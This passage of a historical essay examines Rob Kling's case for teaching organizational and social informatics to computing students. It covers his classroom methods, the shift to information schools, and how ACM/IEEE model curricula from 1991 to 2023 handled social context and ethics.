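Kling then admitted that organizational informatics could not answer Reinecke. Deciding whether a company's systems harm citizens requires describing the citizens' interests separately from the company's, and a field that studies organizations doesn't provide a way to do that.

Kling's main example was privacy. A company may gain by collecting and sharing data about its customers, while the customers would prefer that it did not. He and his colleagues Mark Ackerman and Jonathan Allen looked at how popular business school textbooks on information systems dealt with this conflict. One of the most popular had about four pages on privacy out of 776. It listed five principles from an influential federal report but did not apply them to any of the dozens of cases elsewhere in the book.

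Kling concluded that organizational informatics focused too narrowly on organizations to meet all the public responsibilities of computing professionals, even though his definition of the field covered the effects of computer systems on an organization's clients. One could blame this narrowness on the business schools, which he had already criticized for studying too narrow a range of organizations, but Kling himself treated their textbooks as introductions to organizational informatics. From the mid-1990s he promoted a wider field, social informatics, which studies information technology in its institutional and cultural setting, both inside and outside organizations. This was a better basis for teaching professional responsibility, but it meant adding more material to a degree that already had little room.

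### Conflicting texts and a class newsgroup

Kling gave students articles instead of a single textbook. They came from newspapers, science and business magazines, and computer science, law and social science journals, and some were by writers he strongly disagreed with. He thought textbooks made complex ideas accessible but tended to avoid controversy, while graduates would have to deal with confusing and conflicting claims at work. He also complained that computing courses often taught students to look for "the right way" or "the optimal way," as if it did not matter how different users saw a system.

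In *The Centrality of Organizations in the Computerization of Society*, Kling (1996) introduced several pairs of readings in an anthology he edited. In one pair, Barnaby Feder portrayed Wells Fargo as a tightly managed bank whose computer systems suited its purposes, while Douglas Frantz described how Bank of America spent $60 million trying to get a $20 million system to work and then abandoned it. Kling wanted readers to notice that the two writers made different assumptions about how organizations behave. However, the accounts may differ because the banks themselves did.

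Another pair was more useful because both writers discussed Lotus Notes. David Kirkpatrick, a journalist at *Fortune*, claimed that such software spreads power through a company and upsets managers near the top. Kling contrasted this with Orlikowski's study, in which partners with secure jobs were more willing to learn the program than junior consultants were. Kling also pointed out that Kirkpatrick was partly speculating, whereas Orlikowski had watched people at work. Students could therefore learn to ask how a writer knows something as well as what the writer assumes.

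Kling usually began the course with what he called technological utopian and anti-utopian writing. Utopian writers imagine that a technology will easily make life enchanting and free for nearly everyone, while anti-utopian writers describe how technology supports a harsh and miserable society. According to Kling, many of his students liked the utopian stories and readily dismissed critics of computerization as biased or opposed to progress.

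He then required them to discuss the course in an electronic newsgroup, an early kind of online forum, and some of them complained. A few had to go to a campus computing center to read and post messages. They would have made the trip for "real computer work" such as programming, but not for reading and writing. Even students who liked the newsgroup had to set aside time for it, because the discussion soon moved on. But some shy students felt more able to express themselves.

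Kling used these reactions as material for class discussion. The students all used the same software, but their experience of it depended on their schedules, their temperaments, their access to a computer and whether he made posting compulsory. Those who disliked compulsory posting could see that a better program would not have helped them much. This was a clever way to teach context dependence, since students could hardly dismiss their own complaints about computers as biased. Kling believed many students found his approach refreshing and exciting, but he did not compare what they learned with what students learned from lectures and a textbook.

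### Time, cost and old examples

Kling acknowledged that the research was scattered across several disciplines, written in their jargon and uneven in quality, and that some of its controversies took years to resolve. Few students would have more than one term of 10 to 16 weeks for the subject, and some computer science professors looked down on it as "soft." He also said teachers knew relatively little about which exercises and projects worked best.

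The most serious difficulty was class size. Kling wanted regular discussion among students and instructors, which requires smaller classes than lectures do, and he admitted that such methods "do not scale up well." This weakens his earlier objection that handing the subject over to other disciplines was no solution on a national scale, because his own teaching methods would have been hard to extend to 40,000 graduates a year. At 25 students per class, they would have required 1,600 classes annually.

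Kling also found that students had trouble seeing the point of cases about obsolete technology, so even excellent books seemed dated after a few years. Dijkstra had warned universities against teaching material that would soon lose its relevance. Kling's answer was to teach students how to evaluate new claims, since what they learned in one course would be only a small fraction of what they needed ten years later.

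Some cases remain relevant for years. In *First reading assignment*, a later MIT course on computer systems assigned the Therac-25 investigation. Fleischman and Crawford found failures of testing, hazard analysis and response to accident reports in the Boeing 737 Max accidents of 2018 and 2019 that were similar to those in the Therac-25 case.

### Huff and Martin's framework

In December 1995, Chuck Huff and C. Dianne Martin published a framework for teaching ethical computing. By Kling's account, they considered ethics and social analysis equally important. They also thought students should learn to identify the relevant features of a computing project's social context, which was close to his own view. Kling objected that they did not explain how technically minded students could learn both subjects in a single term, and observed that most teachers emphasized one or the other.

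That practical objection is fair, but the Therac-25 case shows why Huff and Martin wanted both social analysis and ethics in the curriculum. AECL told the physicist at Tyler that it knew of no other overdoses. Social analysis could help explain how a company loses track of accident reports, but it would not settle whether an engineer who remembered the Hamilton accident should contradict his employer.

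## What computing degrees adopted, 1996–2026

Kling had argued for years that computer science departments needed people who studied organizations. He was still in Irvine's computer science department when he wrote his 1996 paper on teaching, but he left that year for the School of Library and Information Science at Indiana University. The dean there, Blaise Cronin, was adding an information science program to a traditional library school. According to Haigh's *Rob Kling*, Cronin later said that hiring Kling had a "legitimating effect" on the school and its discipline. At Indiana, Kling and his colleagues set up an interdisciplinary Center for Social Informatics.

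### A wider field

In *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change*, Kling (2000) explained why the field needed a new name. Researchers published in the journals of several disciplines, each with its own terms, so even specialists had trouble finding important studies. He also hoped a common name would get designers and social analysts to talk to each other. Researchers had concentrated on organizations in the 1970s and 1980s because most of the computers were there. By 2000 many people had a computer at home, and public access to the internet raised questions about family life, entertainment and schooling that a study of one firm could not answer.

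The name "organizational informatics" survived for a while. Kling, Star and colleagues (1997) used both it and "social informatics" in *Human Centered Systems in the Perspective of Organizational and Social Informatics*. Sawyer and Rosenbaum (2000), in *Social Informatics in the Information Sciences*, defined organizational informatics as the part of social informatics that deals with people inside identifiable organizations, but used "social informatics" for both for convenience. The shared name made it harder to tell whether a course in social informatics taught students to analyze an organization, which was what Kling had asked for in 1993.

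Kling considered it a durable finding of the field that simple predictions about computers' effects fail. Early researchers had asked whether computers made work better or worse, or whether they centralized organizations, and the answer was "Sometimes X, and sometimes Y." Designers can't do much with that answer unless they know what the result depends on. In Kling's account, the effect on working life depended partly on how much power the workers had. Clerks did less well than professionals on average, and secretaries sometimes gained more than the women who processed transactions in the back rooms of banks. In his city government studies, computer systems tended to strengthen whichever group already controlled the computing.

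Sawyer and Rosenbaum give an example that would be more useful to a designer. A law firm began building an expert system, a program that applies rules to imitate specialist judgment, to replace the clerks who coded documents used as evidence. Lucy Suchman studied the clerks and found that their work often required more complex judgments than such a system could make. She recommended a system that would help them instead. An ethics class might have asked whether the firm should replace its clerks, but it would not have discovered that the firm misunderstood their work.

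### Advice on teaching

Kling and four colleagues wrote *Learning from Social Informatics* (2000), a report sponsored by the National Science Foundation. Three of the five, Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer, also wrote *Understanding and communicating social informatics* (2005), which has a chapter on teaching. The chapter lists seven ideas for students to learn. The setting in which people use a technology affects what it means to them. Its use creates winners and losers, often has paradoxical effects and has ethical aspects. People can configure the same technology in different ways, it follows a trajectory over time, and its design and use change together. One of the seven ideas is about ethics, and most of the others are about how to analyze a system in use.

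Robbin, Hara and Day (2005), in *Social Informatics Education in I-Schools*, summarize Kling and his co-authors' advice on teaching these ideas. Students should learn techniques for identifying a system's social consequences. They should consider the system from the point of view of everyone it affects, without automatically adopting the goals of whoever commissioned it. Teachers should use case studies, projects in the university or local community, and internships. Kling and his co-authors wanted teachers to build the content into the whole curriculum and fit it to each discipline, rather than use a single program for every kind of computing degree.

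Spreading the subject through existing courses differed from Kling's 1993 request for a series of separate courses. It partly answers the objection that a four-year degree has no room for the subject, but it depends on professors of databases or networks being willing and able to teach it. The 2005 book lists persuading such teachers to value the subject among the problems still to be solved.

### Computer science and the information schools

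In *Critical Professional Discourses About Information and Communications Technologies and Social Life* (2002), Kling wrote of his argument from the previous decade, "I don't believe that my argument was particularly influential." He repeated it, citing newer failures, including the collapse of many internet companies. He also compared software projects with suspension bridges. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied how earlier bridges failed. Engineers can learn from bridge collapses because they happen in public, but companies can keep failed computer systems largely private.

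The comparison is a good reason to teach from detailed case studies, since students and working professionals would otherwise see few failures besides their own. It does not show that graduates lacked the knowledge to prevent the failures Kling mentioned, and he acknowledged that other managers and professionals also played key roles in them.

Kling cited Freeman and Aspray, who reported that American universities awarded about 25,000 bachelor's and 10,000 master's degrees in computer science a year. He suspected that relatively few of these students had encountered a serious critical treatment of computing and society, since few departments required a course on it. He also made the broader claim that most professionals were poorly prepared to foresee how their systems might fail, basing it on more than 30 years of research, teaching and consulting. He had made much the same claim in 1993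 and still had no survey to support it, though he said it could be studied more systematically.

Kling also thought computer science departments were producing less critical research on computing and society than in the late 1970s, although the field as a whole was growing. He blamed a "critical chill," an explanation he admitted was speculative. In the 1960s, scholars in other fields had thought of computer science as programming, and computer scientists raised their standing by treating mathematics as their only real theory. This influenced which graduate students they admitted, how they judged research and what they put in the curriculum.

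As part of his evidence, Kling cited a May 2002 web search in which he found about 900 results for "logical foundations of computer science" and none for "social foundations of computer science." He also reported that some researchers had moved to information schools in the 1990s, as he had. The search shows how computer scientists used the word "foundations," but not why those researchers left. They may have left because another school made them a better offer, regardless of the atmosphere in their old departments.

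Kling now put his hopes in these information schools, most of which had grown out of library schools, and in new schools of informatics or information technology. Michigan and Washington had renamed their library schools, and at least a dozen other universities had restructured theirs. Indiana's new School of Informatics taught social informatics to undergraduates, and a "social impact perspective" was among the competencies that every student at Pennsylvania State University's new school was meant to develop.

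This resembled the solution he had rejected in 1993, when he said that relying on other departments would not work on a national scale. His objection still applied because, by his own account, computer science and information systems departments still educated the largest number of professionals. A good course at an information school does not help a computer science student whose university has no such school or whose degree leaves no time to take it.

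Haigh reached a similar verdict in his obituary of Kling the following year, calling the subject "marginal to the point of invisibility" in the American computer science curriculum. He reported that reinvented library schools, and new schools of informatics at a handful of universities, had begun to treat social informatics or organizational informatics as a core area. Haigh, a historian of computing, was summing up a career and gave no course counts for either claim.

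Robbin, Hara and Day tried such a count in 2005. They read the course titles and descriptions of the 56 library school programs accredited by the American Library Association, and looked for syllabi and instructors' research interests. They found the task nearly impossible. A course called "Digital Library," for example, might teach students to build one, archive material in it, manage it or study its social effects, depending on who taught it. Most schools had a course in information policy, which might or might not count, and only six offered a wider range.

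This suggests that Kling's ideas had made limited progress even in library schools. But the review left out Indiana's School of Informatics and Pennsylvania State's program, two of the places he had thought most promising. Robbin and colleagues also looked only at what schools offered, not at what students learned or whether they later built better systems.

The Indiana center, since renamed the Rob Kling Center for Social Informatics, is still open in 2026 as part of a school of informatics, computing and engineering. Its director is Noriko Hara, one of the three people who attempted the 2005 count. It offers a doctoral minor, fellowships and a speaker series. The minor resembles the one that *Computing the Future* recommended for doctoral students in computer science, but it won't reach most people who write software for hospitals and banks, because few of them take a doctorate.

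### How critical was Kling's program?

Some of the most detailed criticism of Kling's teaching program came from colleagues who supported it. Robbin and colleagues thought it was fair to call the program incomplete. Kling insisted on evidence but never explicitly discussed training students in research methods. This omission matters because he wanted some courses to send students out to observe organizations, and a student who doesn't know how to interview people may come back with only the manager's opinion. Robbin and colleagues also thought he neglected history and said little about how individuals make their own choices.

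Kling said that many professionals took "critical" to mean finding fault, but he meant the kind of analysis Roebling had applied to the bridges he loved. For Robbin and colleagues, this meant comparing what people claim about computers with what happens when others use them. Although that seems to call for field research, they point out that Kling's work on education mostly interpreted texts and ways of talking. They defend this as a broader idea of evidence than many social scientists accept.

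Their defense works for some of his claims. Close reading can show that a magazine describes computers as a force for freedom. But finding out whether graduates can foresee a system's failures would require testing the graduates or following them into their jobs.

In *On Rob Kling*, Robbin and Day say that Kling never rejected theories of rational and efficient organizations outright, and used them whenever they explained what he saw. This answers another possible charge, that he dismissed such theories because he disliked them. By their account, he was more open-minded than his attacks on systems rationalism suggest.

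Robbin and Day also see his criticism as a way of destroying illusions and challenging what people are doing and why. Kling usually presented the subject to computer scientists as a way to prevent failures, which is a more comfortable aim, but he thought the two went together. He noted that some reorganizations built around new computer systems counted as successes even though firms had fired thousands of employees and lost important expertise. An analyst who accepted the managers' definition of success would have missed the loss. Still, a department that wanted more reliable software could reasonably welcome help in preventing failures and hesitate to challenge what people were doing, because many of its students would go to work for such managers.

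### The model curricula

ACM and its partner societies publish model curricula, which set out what a computer science degree should cover. Departments do not have to follow them, so the curricula are better evidence of what the profession officially wants than of what departments teach.

The profession had officially accepted part of Kling's case before he made it. According to *From Awareness to Action*, the 1991 model curriculum placed a "social and professional context" alongside nine core subject areas. In a passage that ACM later reprinted, the curriculum's task force wrote that graduates must be able to predict how a product will change the setting where people start to use it. It was still undecided how much time the subject would get, and whether students would learn to study the setting or only to worry about the changes.

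The March 2000 draft of IEEE Computer Society and ACM's *Computing Curricula 2001* required 16 hours of class time on "Social and Professional Issues." Intellectual property got three hours, the most of any unit. The risks and liabilities of safety-critical systems, which would have been a natural place to teach the Therac-25 accidents, got two. Methods of analysis also got two. *Social, Ethical, and Professional Issues* divides that unit into four topics, two of which are about ethical arguments and choices. Another, "understanding the social context of design," is close to what Kling wanted, but it would get half an hour if a teacher divided the time equally.

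The 2013 guidelines called the area "Social Issues and Professional Practice." The 2013 version of ACM's *SEP* lists 11 hours in a first tier of required topics and 5 in a second. Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computer Science Curricula 2023* that a department had to cover all of the first tier but only 80 percent of the second. The total was therefore still at most 16 hours. Kling expected most students to have a single term for social analysis, which comes to 30 to 48 hours at three class hours a week. The 16 hours also had to cover copyright, privacy, professional writing and the environment.

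Organizations hardly appear among the required topics of 2013. In the hour set aside for social context, students are meant to learn to interpret the social context of a design and to use data to evaluate how well the design works. Kling would have welcomed both goals. But the topics listed for that hour are the social implications of a networked world and the effects of social media on culture, and studying these would not teach a student how to find out why a hospital's staff avoid its new records system. "Organizational policies" appear as an example under a required topic on sustainability. The clearest statement of Kling's view, that software depends on its users' skills and on "organizational processes and policies," is also under sustainability, but as an elective. Safety-critical systems no longer have a separate unit in this area, although safety remains an example under professional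 accountability.

Ethics fared better, since students had to learn to evaluate ethical arguments and professional codes. The second tier also included whistle-blowing, which is directly relevant to the Therac-25 case.

This kind of teaching can come close to organizational analysis without including it. In one second-tier exercise, students had to write a policy on acceptable computer use at work, with measures to enforce it. A student could write a clear policy without asking any of the questions Kling had raised in 1996 about the software that deleted employees' games, such as how the company treated unpaid overtime.

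The 2013 guidelines did match the later advice of Kling and his colleagues about where to teach such subjects. The guidelines recommended one required course plus short modules in technical courses, and stated that a separate course alone would be against the spirit of the recommendations. In a software engineering course, for instance, students might discuss conflicts between a developer's obligations to the customer and to the people who will use the system. That discussion could lead to organizational analysis if the teacher asked how the customer's managers and staff came to want different things.

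ACM's 2022 draft of *SEP* for the next edition proposed nearly doubling the time, to 17 first-tier and 14 second-tier hours, with social context rising from three hours to five. It said that computing teachers should explain how these topics apply to computing, but that programs should be willing to "lean heavily on complementary courses" from the humanities and social sciences. This is closer to the narrower version of Kling's argument, which allows departments to share the teaching, than to what he asked for in 1993.

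The final edition, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence joined in producing, appeared in January 2024. It replaced the two tiers with what ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) calls "CS Core" and "KA Core" topics. Kumar and colleagues define CS Core, which they kept to a minimum, as what every graduate must know, and KA Core as topics recommended for in-depth study. They renamed the social area "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" and gave it 11 units, including a new one on diversity and accessibility. They wrote that societal and ethical concerns had "risen sharply." They also gave mathematics more hours, so the change did not weaken the tradition Kling thought too dominant.

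The biggest change is that social questions are now part of the technical subjects. Of the 16 other areas in the 2023 guidelines, 12 have a unit on society, ethics or a related subject. Algorithms and operating systems each have one, and the unit in artificial intelligence covers the field's applications and impact on society. Kling and his co-authors recommended this kind of integration, which goes well beyond anything in the 1989 account of the discipline that he criticized.

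None of the 11 units in the social area has "organization" in its title. The only area of the guidelines with that word in its title, "Architecture and Organization," covers the organization of hardware. Software engineering is one of the four areas without a social unit, even though it is where students learn to work in teams and find out what a customer needs. A teacher could still cover much of Kling's subject under "Product Requirements" by having students watch people work before deciding what to build.
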